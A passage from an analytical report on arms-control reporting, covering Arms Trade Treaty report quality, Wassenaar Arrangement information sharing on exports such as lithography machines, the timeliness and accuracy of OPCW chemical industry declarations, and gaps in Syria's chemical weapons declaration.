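- mark transfers as authorized or actual
- give either the number of items or their value

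Of the 113 states that owed a report, 26 (23%) passed. The most common reason for failure was not reporting at all, with 36 states having sent no report by the cut-off date. About 24 more had sent a confidential report, whose detail the Monitor could not see. About 27 had published a report that failed on at least one of the other points, so roughly half of the public reports passed.

Marksteiner said almost half had met the standard for 2015. If she was using the same base, that would be nearly 30 of the 61 states then due to report, or about 60% of the reports those states had published. Quality among public reports has therefore slipped, but by much less than the fall from almost half to 23% suggests. Control Arms also noted that more states than in the previous year broke down their figures by weapon type and distinguished authorized from actual transfers.

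The test measures detail, not completeness or accuracy. Marksteiner named Poland and the Netherlands among the most transparent states in Europe, yet both had withheld information on weapons for Ukraine. A state could also pass with wrong figures, since the Monitor reads what governments submit and does not inspect shipments.

### Is confidentiality worth the cost?

The case for allowing confidential reports is that some governments might otherwise send none. Confidential reports can still serve one of the treaty's purposes, building confidence among its members, because members can read every report, including China's. Reporting only to members may be an acceptable compromise for a country that fears revealing its stocks to an armed group or a hostile neighbour outside the treaty. If the treaty required publication, the fifteen states that have never published a report under it would be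 the most likely to stop reporting.

No one knows how many states would stop reporting if they could no longer do so confidentially, because the treaty's members have never withdrawn that option. The evidence is mixed. Finland and Greece each went back to public reporting for 2024 and still filed on time. But the share of members reporting by the first conference stopped falling at about the time confidential reports became common. Confidentiality may have kept reluctant states reporting, although many other things changed in those years.

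The drawback of confidential reporting is easier to see. No inspector checks the reports, so much of the scrutiny comes from researchers, such as those at the Stimson Center and the ATT Monitor, who can analyse only the public ones. They can tell the British government that its report omits imports, but they cannot know whether a confidential report has the same gap. Wilton Park, a British government conference centre, says confidential reports also make it harder to show what the treaty has achieved, which gives states less reason to report.

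Keeping an entire report confidential also seems unnecessary for most of the reasons governments give. Article 13(3) already lets a state leave out a sensitive item and publish the rest. Stohl and Bramlett recommend deciding case by case what to withhold. A state could, for instance, give the value of a shipment instead of the quantity. They also suggest that the secretariat publish anonymous totals from the confidential reports. Finland tried another compromise for 2023, publishing its export data and restricting access to its import data.

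Some governments may refuse even these arrangements, and a confidential report from them is still better than no report. Probably fewer governments would refuse than now report confidentially, since Brazil and China, two of the largest countries that do so, already publish part of the same information through a voluntary register.

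## What do Wassenaar members report to one another?

Unlike the Arms Trade Treaty, the Wassenaar Arrangement keeps every report confidential, and most of what outsiders know about its reporting record comes from two American audits in 2002. Members tell one another about arms deliveries, export licences they have refused, and sales of the more sensitive dual-use goods. In 2002 lithography machines were not among those, so members reported when they refused a licence to export one but not when one was sold.

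### A club of suppliers

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc and China through a committee called CoCom, in which any member could veto another's sale. In 1993 its members agreed to abolish it, and three years later 33 countries, including Russia, founded the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Arms Control Association notes that Wassenaar members cannot veto one another's exports.

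Wassenaar now has 42 members and a secretariat in Vienna, but no treaty or inspectorate. The members agree by consensus on lists of goods that need an export licence. Each government then decides for itself whether to grant a licence, and tells the others about some of its decisions.

The US Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the arrangement twice in 2002. In April, its *Export Controls* (2002) described exchanging information and views as the members' only means of pursuing their goal of preventing "destabilizing accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods. The members had never agreed on which countries to worry about. They informally understood that exports to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea deserved special care, but Russia's representative said his government treated Iran as a "normal country".

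### The reporting tiers

The reporting rules come from the 1996 founding text, *The Wassenaar Arrangement*, whose provisions members call the Initial Elements. The text divides dual-use goods into a basic tier and a second tier, the Sensitive List, which has a "very sensitive" subset. In December 2000, about 76% of the dual-use items were in the basic tier. The table combines the founding text with GAO's summaries of it.

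| Event | What members report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of major arms or small arms to a non-member | The delivery, under one of eight categories | Every six months |
| Refused licence, basic tier | Totals by destination and type of item, with a brief reason but no buyer | Twice a year, within 90 days of the end of each six-month period |
| Refused licence, Sensitive List | Each refusal, with the buyer's name and address, any intermediary and the stated use | Preferably within 30 days, at most 60 |
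| Licence granted or goods shipped, basic tier | Nothing | – |
| Licence granted or goods shipped, Sensitive List | Totals by destination and type of item, with no buyer | Twice a year |
| Licence granted for a sale that another member refused in the past three years | A notice to all members | Preferably within 30 days, at most 60 |

These reports cover only exports to countries outside the group. They would not include a Dutch sale to a Japanese factory, because Japan is a member.

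Suppose a member approves the sale of 40 machines to a non-member country and refuses the sale of two more. If the machines are in the basic tier, the other members learn only that it refused two, and it can wait until late September to tell them about a refusal made on 1 January. If the machines are on the Sensitive List, the others learn within 60 days who wanted the two machines and what for, and later that 40 machines went to that country. They don't learn which factories received the 40 in either case.

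Companies supply the information that members report about items on the Sensitive List. An archived US Commerce Department page, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, directs American exporters to the rules on reporting shipments of sensitive items, because the government needs that information for its own reports to the other members.

The Wassenaar Arrangement does not require members to refuse a sale because another member has refused it. A member that approves a sale "essentially identical" to a refused one only has to notify the others afterwards. Even this rule is hard to apply to basic goods, because the reported totals do not name the buyer who was refused, so the member approving the later sale may not know about the refusal.

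In May 1998 the United States refused to let the American company Emcore sell a machine to a semiconductor institute in Hebei, China. The machine deposits thin crystal layers and can make chips for missiles and satellites. Aixtron, a German company, sold the institute an equivalent machine. The United States protested to Germany, but Wassenaar has no rule against selling what another member has refused to sell. The three other main export control groups, which cover nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological goods, expect a member to consult the refusing government before making such a sale.

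### Where lithography machines fall

Lithography machines are entry 3B001.f on the dual-use list, under production and test equipment in the electronics category. GAO found that, on the December 2000 list, the only chipmaking machines in the Sensitive tier were of the crystal-growing type that Emcore made, which was one of the 26 entries for equipment. Lithography machines were therefore in the basic tier, and members did not have to report sales of them to one another.

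A record of refusals covers very little of the trade. Between fiscal years 1997 and 2000, the US government reviewed nearly $1.6 billion of licence applications to export chipmaking equipment and materials to China. It denied 0.4% of the equipment applications by value. It returned about a quarter of the equipment applications without a decision, which does not count as a refusal.

A machine could be sold without appearing in any member's reports. For example, in 2001 SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker, ordered a machine for writing patterns onto masks from ETEC, a California company. The American licence took so long that SMIC cancelled the order and bought from Micronic in Sweden. The United States had not refused the licence, so it had no refusal to report. Sweden had no sale to report either, because this kind of machine was not on the Sensitive List.

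Members revise the lists every year, so lithography's tier may have changed since 2000. The tiers are public, even though the reports are not. The UK government's *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025), for example, labels each entry from Wassenaar as W (basic list), WS (Sensitive) or WVS (Very Sensitive).

A move to the Sensitive List would be of limited help, because sales reports would still be twice-yearly totals that don't identify buyers. GAO reviewed such reports for the crystal-growing machines and found that they contained too little detail about the machines' capabilities or the buyer's intended use to judge a country's chipmaking capacity. Reports on lithography tools would probably have the same problem, because a fab's output depends heavily on the exact model.

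### How well members reported

GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002) found that only about 36% of the refusal notices that Wassenaar members sent between 1997 and 2001 were on time. About half of the members were late. The percentage covers only notices that were sent, because nobody outside each government knew how many it should have sent.

Wassenaar's secretariat objected that it was still entering old notices into a new database, and that any analysis before early 2003 would be flawed. The objection was reasonable because members had sent paper reports in different formats, which made the entries hard to compare. But missing notices alone are unlikely to explain the low rate of punctual notices. To raise that rate from 36% to 80%, the secretariat would have needed to find another 220 punctual notices for every 100 notices that GAO counted.

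Delays in reporting a refusal matter because the buyer can try another supplier, and the chair of one export control group told GAO that a month was more than enough time to find one. National procedures caused some of the delays. The United States, for instance, did not report a refusal until the exporter had appealed or given up the right to appeal.

GAO also found that between 45% and 65% of members in each of the four export control groups had never reported a refusal. The published version of its report does not identify Wassenaar's figure. Three countries accounted for 66% of all 951 refusal notices. Officials could only guess why some members had reported none. Some may have received few licence applications, or refused none. Australia, France and Japan informally discouraged companies from applying for licences they were unlikely to get, so there was no refusal to report.

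The United States reported far more refusals than most members, but its reporting also had gaps. Between 1996 and 2001, it did not report 27 refusals of items on the Australia Group's list to that group, which deals with chemical and biological goods. The State Department argued that it had refused those licences for reasons other than chemical and biological weapons. Officials at the group's secretariat replied that members should report every refusal of a listed item. A Wassenaar member could make an argument like the State Department's, because the founding text calls for reports on licences refused "pursuant to the purposes of the arrangement".

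Members can also work from different lists. The European Union adopted the December 2000 changes within three months, while the United States took 15 months to adopt them all. During that time, an item could be reportable for one and not for the other.

The State Department told GAO that none of these shortcomings mattered much for stopping the spread of weapons. It considered broader exchanges more valuable, such as warnings about front companies and buying patterns, and saw no clear benefit in sharing information about approved sales. Its preference for warnings is reasonable, since knowing the name of a front company may stop more sales than a late notice of one refusal. The department was less consistent about approvals, because five days before the date of its letter, one of its deputy assistant secretaries had said that members should share more information about them.

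For a registry, the missing approvals are the greater weakness, because warnings about front companies can't be used to count machines. According to GAO, a Commerce Department study concluded in 1999 that export control reports were an ineffective way to track accumulations of technology, and a study group of two Washington think tanks agreed in 2001. The group's recommendations, published by the US government's International Information Programs, included "more robust information exchanges" and a stronger secretariat.

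### What outsiders can know now

The audits are 24 years old, and reporting may well have improved since. In January 2002, most members began using an electronic system that let officials send a refusal notice almost as soon as they issued the refusal, on a form that would not accept empty fields. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) includes guidance on fulfilling national reporting requirements, so members have at least paid attention to the subject.

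No public figures show whether members became more punctual. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), released after that December's annual meeting, says that members "continued to exchange information on transfers". It does not give how many reports were sent, how many members sent them or what share arrived on time. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a reporting rate for Wassenaar, although they can for the Arms Trade Treaty, even when many of that treaty's reports are closed to the public.

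Even the auditors had limited access. They had to request documents through the State Department, and parts of the department delayed them for months. They omitted the names of all countries except the United States from their breakdown of refusals because the information was classified.

### Russia as a member

Every decision needs consensus, so one member can block a change that the other 41 want. Russia was doing so long before 2022. Specialists told GAO in 2002 that Russia had impeded consensus in the three export control groups it belonged to, including on whether to add information to refusal notices and share more about small arms deliveries.

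Evidence on the years since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine mostly concerns the control lists. According to an online encyclopedia article, *Wassenaar Arrangement*, Russian objections limited changes to minor and editorial ones, and from mid-2024 the United Kingdom, Canada and other members introduced matching national controls. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* reports that in November 2025 the European Union also added emerging technologies to its list without agreement in any of the multilateral groups, which it had never done before.

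The blockage was partial. At the December 2025 meeting, Wassenaar members, still including Russia, updated the control list entries on lasers, imaging sensors and seabed surveying equipment, among others, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems. The chair's statement does not mention any change for chipmaking equipment.

The effect on information sharing is harder to establish. No public figures show whether members now share less, and the rules never required them to report refusals to sell to Russia itself, since it is a member. Members do have a reason to hold back, because Russia receives every notice they send. A refusal notice for a sensitive item names the buyer and the reason. If that buyer was secretly purchasing for Russia through a third country, the notice would warn the Russian government that someone had found out.

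Smaller groups of like-minded governments could avoid this problem, and the 2001 study group recommended a supplementary framework among close allies. The British, Canadian and EU measures of 2024 and 2025 partly provide such a framework. They specify which goods need a licence but do not create an exchange of licensing data. If these governments share such data, they probably do so in confidence.

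### What a sellers' record leaves out

Even if members fixed all of this and reported every lithography sale to a non-member on time, with the buyer's name, their reports would be a poor guide to where the world's machines are. The record of new exports would be nearly complete, though, because the Netherlands and Japan, home to ASML, Nikon and Canon, are both members.

It would leave out every machine that one member sells to another, including those in South Korea and the United States, and every machine that a Japanese maker sells at home. It would also leave out machines delivered before the reporting began, and machines that Chinese companies build for Chinese fabs, since China is not a member and would not report them. It would include members' sales to Taiwan, because Taiwan is not a member.

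Buyers report nothing to Wassenaar, so there is no buyer's entry to compare with the seller's. The entry would also record only the sale, so it would not show whether the machine later moved to another site or owner. Governments can attach conditions to a licence, but in 2002 GAO found that US officials in China had not checked any American chipmaking equipment in five years. The Chinese government set the schedule for such checks, and 700 checks on exports of all kinds were still outstanding.

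## How late and how accurate are chemical industry declarations?

Around three-quarters of the states that declare anything under the Chemical Weapons Convention do so on time. Unlike the Wassenaar Arrangement, the convention has inspectors to check its members' reports. Each year the OPCW, the body that carries out the convention, inspects about 200 of the civilian chemical plants that states have declared. Inspectors rarely report a serious problem, but after more than half of their visits they ask for fuller information in future declarations.

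### Four kinds of plant

The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, roughly by how much civilian use they have. Schedule 1 contains weapons agents such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no peaceful use outside research, medicine and the testing of protective equipment. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make mustard gas but also inks and dyes. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a choking gas used as a weapon in the First World War and now used in large quantities to make plastics.

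Six transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals took place in 2017, totalling less than a third of a gram, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019). In 2023, states traded about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals and 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals (OPCW 2025).

Most declared plants make none of the chemicals listed in the convention's schedules. These "other chemical production facilities", as the convention calls them, make ordinary organic chemicals such as solvents or drug ingredients. States must declare them because some have equipment that could also make weapons agents. The table gives the convention's main thresholds and the OPCW's count of plants at the end of 2024.

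| Category | Yearly amount above which a state must declare the plant | Plants to declare | Plants open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams at research and medical laboratories; no minimum at a state's main facility | 28 | 28 |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 457 | 229 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 400 | 374 |
| Other | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 4,617 | 4,441 |

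The last two columns differ because inspection has a higher threshold than declaration. A state must declare a Schedule 3 plant that makes 50 tonnes a year, for example, but inspectors can visit it routinely only if it makes more than 200.

### From the plant to The Hague

A company first has to recognise that it makes or uses something it must declare. This can be hard because the schedules include whole families of compounds. By 2018 the OPCW's online database covered up to 34,500 scheduled chemicals. The company then tells its national authority where its plant is, what the plant does and, for scheduled chemicals, how much it handled. The authority combines the plants' data, adds national totals for imports and exports, and sends the result to the OPCW.

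States make two kinds of annual declaration. The declaration of past activities is normally due on 31 March. The forecast of the coming year's activities is due by 2 October for Schedule 1 facilities and by 1 November for Schedule 2 and 3 plants. States don't have to forecast activities at other plants and only update their list of them each spring.

States submit their forecasts on time more often. For 2026, 35 of the 37 states with Schedule 2 or 3 activities to forecast met the deadline, as did 21 of the 24 with Schedule 1 facilities, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Belgium missed both deadlines.

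The difference probably has more to do with which states send forecasts than with forecasts being easier to send on time. Of the 37 states that sent forecasts, 34 (92%) met the deadline for declaring their past activities for 2024, compared with 35 (66%) of the other 53 states that declared activities for that year. States with Schedule 2 or 3 plants usually have a sizeable chemical industry and officials who deal with it every year.

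Outsiders see very little of what states declare. In 2018 states sent the OPCW 8,926 pages of declarations and related documents, and classified 77% of them. Researchers therefore cannot look for gaps in the declarations as they do in public arms reports, and almost all the evidence on accuracy comes from OPCW inspectors.

### How late the declarations are

For activities in 2024, 69 states met the deadline of 31 March 2025. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) gave an on-time rate of 83%, based on 69 of the 83 states that had declared activities by 31 May. By 31 March 2026, 90 states had declared activities, which lowered the on-time rate to 77%.

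The seven states that lowered the rate sent their declarations between June 2025 and March 2026. Kuwait filed last, submitting its declaration for 2024 on 30 March 2026, 364 days late. It met the deadline for its 2025 declaration, which fell the next day.

The table compares several years and leaves out nil declarations. We assume that the OPCW's annual reports count declarations up to the end of the year they were due. The OPCW's figures for 2022 activities come from its report on 2023.

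| Year of activities | States on time | States that had declared activities | Date of count | On-time rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 75 | 90 | End of 2018 | 83% |
| 2022 | 68 | 85 | End of 2023 | 80% |
| 2024 | 69 | 83 | 31 May 2025 | 83% |
| 2024 | 69 | 89 | End of 2025 | 78% |
| 2024 | 69 | 90 | 31 March 2026 | 77% |
| 2025 | 66 | – | 31 March 2026 | – |

The year-end rate fell from 83% to 80% and then to 78%. That is a difference of only four or five states, and the OPCW notes that punctuality has improved since the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

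The fall from 80% in one annual report to 74.5% (76 of 102 states) in the next probably overstates the real decline. The later figure probably includes nil declarations, since the number of states rose by 17.

The OPCW counted declarations for 2025 on the day of the deadline, before any late ones could arrive, so the count does not give a useful on-time rate. If 90 states again turn out to have something to declare, the rate will be 73%.

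Most of the late states were not very late. Of the 21 that missed the deadline for 2024, Belgium, Iraq and Latvia missed it by one day, and ten filed within 30 days. Four more filed by the end of May.

With the seven days' grace that arms reports get, 75 of the 90 chemical declarations (83%) would have been on time. Of the 77 Arms Trade Treaty reports on 2024 received by March 2026, 50 (65%) arrived within the same grace period. Chemical declarations were therefore more punctual, although both are legally required. The prospect of inspection may be part of the reason, but so may the smaller group of states that have to file chemical declarations.

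Lateness tends to recur in the same states. Of the 69 states that declared on time for 2024, 59 were on time again for 2025, compared with seven of the 21 that had been late. Some of the states that did not declare on time for 2025 may have had nothing to declare that year. Lack of money or staff does not explain every case, because Denmark, Ireland and Singapore, all wealthy states, were late for 2024 and had not filed for 2025 by the deadline. A 2007 decision asks states to warn the OPCW if they expect difficulty in meeting a deadline, but for 2024 only Denmark had done so by the day the declarations were due.

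The OPCW counts a state as on time if at least part of its declaration arrives by the deadline. A state could send its trade totals in March and its list of plants in July and still count as on time. This probably made little difference for 2024, because every date the OPCW lists for the 69 punctual states falls on or before 31 March. Some entries are blank, however, and it is unclear whether those states had nothing to declare in that category or left it out.

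A declaration that meets the deadline can still be premature. Uzbekistan's declaration of past activities for 2024 is dated 5 December 2024, nearly four weeks before the year ended.

### The states that send nothing

By 31 March 2026, 101 of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had submitted declarations for 2024. Of these, 90 declared activities and 11 sent nil declarations. Most of the other 92 were probably still within the rules, because the convention, unlike the Arms Trade Treaty, does not require a nil declaration. Only 80 states have any plant to declare. Some states without one, such as Mauritius and Sri Lanka, declare only national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals.

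The OPCW has to work out which of the states that haven't submitted a declaration are required to. One method is to compare declarations with the previous year's. In spring 2025 it asked eight states that had declared activities for 2023 but not for 2024 whether those activities were still declarable. This method can identify a state that stops reporting, but not one whose first declarable plant has just opened.

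Some states that file no declaration appear in their trading partners' declarations. According to the declarations for 2023, 124 states had bought or sold Schedule 3 chemicals, while only about 100 states file in a typical year. At least twenty or so states must therefore have traded in these chemicals without declaring it. Many could have done so legitimately, because states need not declare small quantities.

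One state, Tonga, had still not filed its initial industry declaration with the OPCW at the end of May 2025, though it was due in July 2003. Tonga is unlikely to be hiding a chemical industry, but its case shows how long a legal duty can go unmet when little seems to be at stake.

### What happens during an inspection

Under the convention, the OPCW must give a state at least 120 hours' notice before inspecting a Schedule 3 or other plant, and inspectors normally have up to 24 hours on site. For a Schedule 2 plant, the notice is at least 48 hours and the inspection can last 96 hours.

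Plant staff first brief the inspectors on the site's layout, products and safety rules. The inspectors then tour the plant, compare what they see with the declaration, and look for signs that anyone is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. Afterwards they discuss their preliminary findings with officials and plant staff before writing a report.

Inspection effort varies a lot by type of plant. In 2024 the OPCW spent an average of 21 inspector days (one inspector working for one day) on each Schedule 1 inspection, 18 on each Schedule 2 inspection and about eight on each inspection of a plant in the "other" category. Teams took and analysed samples in only six of the 200 inspections, so inspectors based most conclusions on observation, documents and conversation.

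The most serious finding an inspection can produce is an "uncertainty", which means the inspectors could not determine whether the state was meeting its obligations. The OPCW's Director-General must then ask the state for clarification and, if the doubt remains, inform the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. An "issue requiring further attention" is less serious, and the OPCW follows it up after the inspection. The least serious finding is a recommendation that the state provide more information in its declarations.

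### What the inspectors found

The 200 inspections in 2024 produced no uncertainties, but 11 led to issues requiring further attention and 108 to recommendations for fuller declarations. Because of errors in state declarations, inspectors visited three plants that were not subject to inspection.

The table adds three earlier years. The figures for 2017 come from the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2017* (2018).

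| Year | Inspections | With issues requiring further attention | With a request for more information | At plants not open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 241 | 23 (9.5%) | 152 separate observations | 9 |
| 2018 | 241 | 13 (5.4%) | 180 (75%) | 5 |
| 2023 | 196 | 10 (5.1%) | 116 (59%) | 2 |
| 2024 | 200 | 11 (5.5%) | 108 (54%) | 3 |

The share of visits that found serious issues has been stable since 2018, at about one in twenty. It almost halved between 2017 and 2018, even though the OPCW inspected the same number of plants of each type in both years, so changes of a few percentage points from one year to the next mean little.

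The share of inspections with a request for more information fell from 75% in 2018 to 54% in 2024. States may be filling in their declarations better, but the OPCW has also changed its inspection software and report templates, which could affect what inspectors write down. The 2017 figure is not comparable, since a single inspection can produce several observations.

The OPCW describes these findings as declaration issues too minor to need further attention, so calling 54% an error rate would be too harsh. Its annual reports do not break the findings down. A wrong telephone number and a missing production line would presumably both count, although the missing line matters much more. At least 81 of the 200 inspections in 2024 produced neither an issue nor a recommendation.

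The visits to the wrong plants are clearer evidence of error. Suppose a plant made 250 tonnes of solvents in 2022 but 150 tonnes in 2023. Inspectors can visit only plants that make more than 200 tonnes, so if the national authority repeats the 2022 figure, a team may travel to a plant it has no right to inspect. The OPCW warns that late declarations have the same effect, because it then has to choose plants from outdated lists.

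Visits to plants that were not open to inspection have become less common, falling from 14 in 2010, when the OPCW carried out 208 industry inspections, to three in 2024. Checking the paperwork in advance helps but does not catch everything. In 2018 the OPCW found a small number of doubtful entries and resolved each one by talking to the state concerned, but five of that year's visits still went to plants that were not open to inspection.

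These visits reveal only one kind of mistake, a declaration that overstates what a plant does. If a state declares 150 tonnes for a plant that makes 250, the plant never enters the pool from which inspectors choose sites for routine inspection. The OPCW could still find the error in other ways, such as during a visit to another part of the same site. Understatements are more worrying for the convention, and the figures give almost no information about how common they are.

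Inspections also do not check every number that states declare. For example, exporters and importers often declare different quantities for the same trade, and inspectors can rarely find out why by visiting a single plant.

### Why the error rate does not extend to all plants

The sample doesn't support an estimate that about 280 of the 5,072 plants open to inspection have issues. That estimate applies the 5.5% rate found at visited plants to all plants, but the OPCW inspects the four categories at very different rates. In 2024 it visited 39% of the Schedule 1 facilities and 18% of the Schedule 2 plants, but only 3% of the Schedule 3 plants and 3% of the others. At that pace it would visit a Schedule 2 plant every five or six years, and one of the other plants about once in 32 years.

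The rate of issues also varies widely by category. The breakdown in the report on 2018 lets one estimate how many plants in each category had issues.

| Category | Inspections in 2018 | With issues | Rate | Plants open to inspection | Estimated plants with issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 1 | 9% | 26 | 2 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 9 | 21% | 208 | 45 |
| Schedule 3 | 19 | 0 | 0% | 357 | 0 |
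| Other | 169 | 3 | 1.8% | 4,264 | 76 |

The last column adds up to about 120 plants. Applying the overall rate of 5.4% to all the plants would give about 260, more than twice as many, because Schedule 2 plants had nine of the 13 issues but made up only about 4% of the plants.

Even the lower estimate is uncertain. Most of it depends on three inspections out of 169, so the 95% confidence interval for that category alone runs from about 15 to about 220 plants. The zero for Schedule 3 is no more reliable, since three of 19 such inspections had led to issues the year before.

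Within each category, some plants are also more likely to be chosen than others. For Schedule 1 and 2, the OPCW considers the risk each plant poses. It selects Schedule 3 and other plants at random, with weights that reflect geography and what it knows about each plant. Since 2014 it has also been less likely to select some sites that belong to more than one category, because a site inspected under one set of rules counts as previously inspected under the others.

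The convention also limits inspectors to 20 Schedule 3 and other plants a year in any one country. This protects countries with large industries from constant visits, but makes each of their plants less likely to be inspected. In 2018 Asia had 58% of the plants open to inspection and received 42% of the inspections, while the UN's Western group had 32% of the plants and received 39%. If declarations are better in one region than in another, this imbalance will also make the overall rate misleading.

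An analyst who had the selection probabilities and the result of each inspection could correct for all these weights. The OPCW publishes only totals, so outsiders can correct for plant type in some years and for little else.

### The plants that nobody declared

The OPCW chooses sites for routine inspections from the plants that states have declared. If a country declares 80 of its 100 declarable plants and describes each one perfectly, the OPCW could inspect all 80 and find no errors, and the results would not reveal the missing 20.

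The convention lets any party request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory, declared or not. No party requested one in 2017, 2018, 2023 or 2024. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the government that made it would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, so most governments probably prefer to raise their suspicions in private.

The OPCW's best figure on its lists of plants has the same limitation. In its report on 2024, the OPCW found that states had updated the entries for 99.5% of the other plants they needed to declare, up from 97.4% in the report on 2018. The high share suggests that the states that neglect their lists have few plants. But the OPCW relies mainly on states to tell it how many plants there are, so a plant that no government has declared would be missing from both the updated entries and the total.

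## Why were Syria's and Libya's chemical weapons declarations incomplete?

Syria and Libya both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under pressure and declared only part of their chemical weapons stockpiles. In each country, inspectors saw the undeclared weapons only after the government had fallen. By the time Syria's government fell, it had amended its declaration 20 times, and the OPCW had doubted the declaration for more than ten years. The evidence that the government hid weapons deliberately is strong for Syria and weaker for Libya, although war and lost records probably explain some of the gaps in Syria's declaration.

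### What a new member must declare

Article III of the convention requires a new member to submit a declaration within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it. The declaration must state whether the member has chemical weapons and, if so, give their locations, quantities, a detailed inventory and a general plan for destroying them. It must also list every plant that has made chemical weapons on the member's territory since 1 January 1946, and any laboratory or test site built mainly to develop them. Empty bombs and shells also count if they were designed to carry a chemical agent. The convention puts these in "category three", which, as ThePrint explains, also includes equipment for releasing chemical weapons.

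The OPCW then has to check whether the declaration accounts for everything the state made. Suppose a state made 100 tonnes of nerve agent and declares 80. The other 20 tonnes may be in a hidden bunker, or the army may have used some in tests, spilled some and burned the rest before the state joined. Only records, witnesses or chemical traces can show what happened to it. A government that ran its programme in secret may have kept few records, or may claim to have kept few when it has more.

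### Syria's punctual declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 to ward off airstrikes after a chemical attack on the outskirts of Damascus, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The OPCW's *Review of the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) reports that Syria acceded on 14 September, disclosed the outline of its programme five days later, sent more information on 2 October and filed its formal declaration on 23 October. The convention had taken effect for Syria on 14 October, so the declaration arrived three weeks before the 30-day deadline.

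The declared chemicals left Syria in 2014, and other states have since destroyed all of them. But within months of the declaration, OPCW staff had found gaps and contradictions in it. Several members raised concerns at an Executive Council meeting in April 2014, and the Director-General set up the Declaration Assessment Team to check whether the declaration was accurate and complete.

### How the team looked for what was missing

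The Declaration Assessment Team had to find items missing from Syria's declaration, which is harder than counting the bombs at a declared site and comparing the total with the list. It had to do this during a war and with the consent of the government that had written the declaration.

Production logs and delivery notes could have helped verify Syria's explanations, but Syria reported that it had no supporting documents. The two sides therefore agreed to use site visits, written statements, and interviews with people who had worked on the programme. By October 2022 the team had held 24 rounds of consultations, interviewed 43 people (some more than once), and made 39 visits to 14 sites. OPCW-approved laboratories analysed 164 samples from those visits.

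Sampling was by far the most productive method. Nerve agents break down into other chemicals that can remain on walls and pipes and in soil for years, so a laboratory can sometimes identify an agent long after its removal. Of the 24 "outstanding issues" that the team had raised by October 2022, 16 came from sample results, which included signs of eight chemical warfare agents that Syria had not declared. Seven more concerned large quantities of agents, ingredients or munitions that Syria had reportedly destroyed, tested or spilled before joining. The last concerned the role of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, a state institute, in the weapons programme.

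In one case, samples contradicted the declaration. Syria had declared a production plant but said it had never used it to make chemical weapons. In October 2020 the OPCW told Syria that, based on evidence gathered since 2014, someone had made nerve agents there or loaded them into weapons. It asked Syria for the types and quantities of these agents. Two years later Syria had still not provided this information.

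A trace in a sample shows that an agent was present, but rarely how much of it there was, and the trace may have an innocent source. The OPCW therefore kept asking Syria for explanations and could not determine how much of the stock was missing.

The team also depended on Syria for access. From June 2016 to April 2019 the two sides dealt with the declaration by letter, and they returned to letters in 2022 after the OPCW had tried for more than a year to arrange another round of talks. The OPCW acknowledged that letters achieved less than visits. Members could have requested a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, but by October 2022 none had ever done so, even for Syria, the most obvious candidate in the convention's history.

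### What the 20 amendments added

By the end of 2024 the former government had submitted 20 amendments. According to the OPCW, they added:

- one production facility
- four research and development facilities
- activities involving six chemical warfare agents
- a "substantial amount" of chemical munitions
- further details on every part of the programme

Syria said it had converted many of the munitions into conventional weapons. Some amendments also corrected the quantities of agents and ingredients it had already declared.

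These are large omissions. The declaration was meant to cover the whole programme, but it left out four research sites, each a building with staff and a budget.

However, the amendments settled little. By October 2022 the team had raised 24 issues and considered four resolved. By the end of 2024 it had raised 26 and considered seven resolved, so the number still open had fallen only from 20 to 19. The open issues involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

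### The former government's answers

Assad's government denied using chemical weapons. It mainly answered questions about its declaration by saying that supporting documents did not exist, that the disputed plant had never operated, and that missing materials were already gone when Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any of these answers could be true of a secret programme in a country that had been at war since 2011.

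Syria's conduct made its answers harder to believe. In 2021 the OPCW proposed a round of talks for May. Syria replied in August and suggested October, then refused a visa to one of the OPCW's experts, according to al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). That July, Syria had reported that an attack on a former weapons plant had destroyed two chlorine cylinders, evidence from a 2018 chemical attack in the town of Douma. OPCW staff had inspected the cylinders eight months earlier at a site 60 kilometres away and told Syria not to move them without written consent.

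Nearly three years after asking why the cylinders had moved, the OPCW had received no reply, according to an OPCW report forwarded to the UN Security Council in *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (Guterres, 2024). The report also describes a dispute over unexpected chemicals in samples from two declared sites. The OPCW wanted "scientifically plausible" explanations by 21 June 2024 and warned that it might otherwise open new issues. Syria answered on the last day, so the government could meet a deadline, as it had in 2013, but the timing of its replies does not indicate their quality.

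Russia, Assad's main foreign backer, blamed the OPCW. Russia's representative told the Security Council that the secretariat had politicised the issue and dragged it out for more than ten years to keep pressure on Syria (United Nations transcript, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The weapons found in 2026 are inconsistent with that complaint, although slow progress alone would be consistent with it.

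### What the new authorities disclosed

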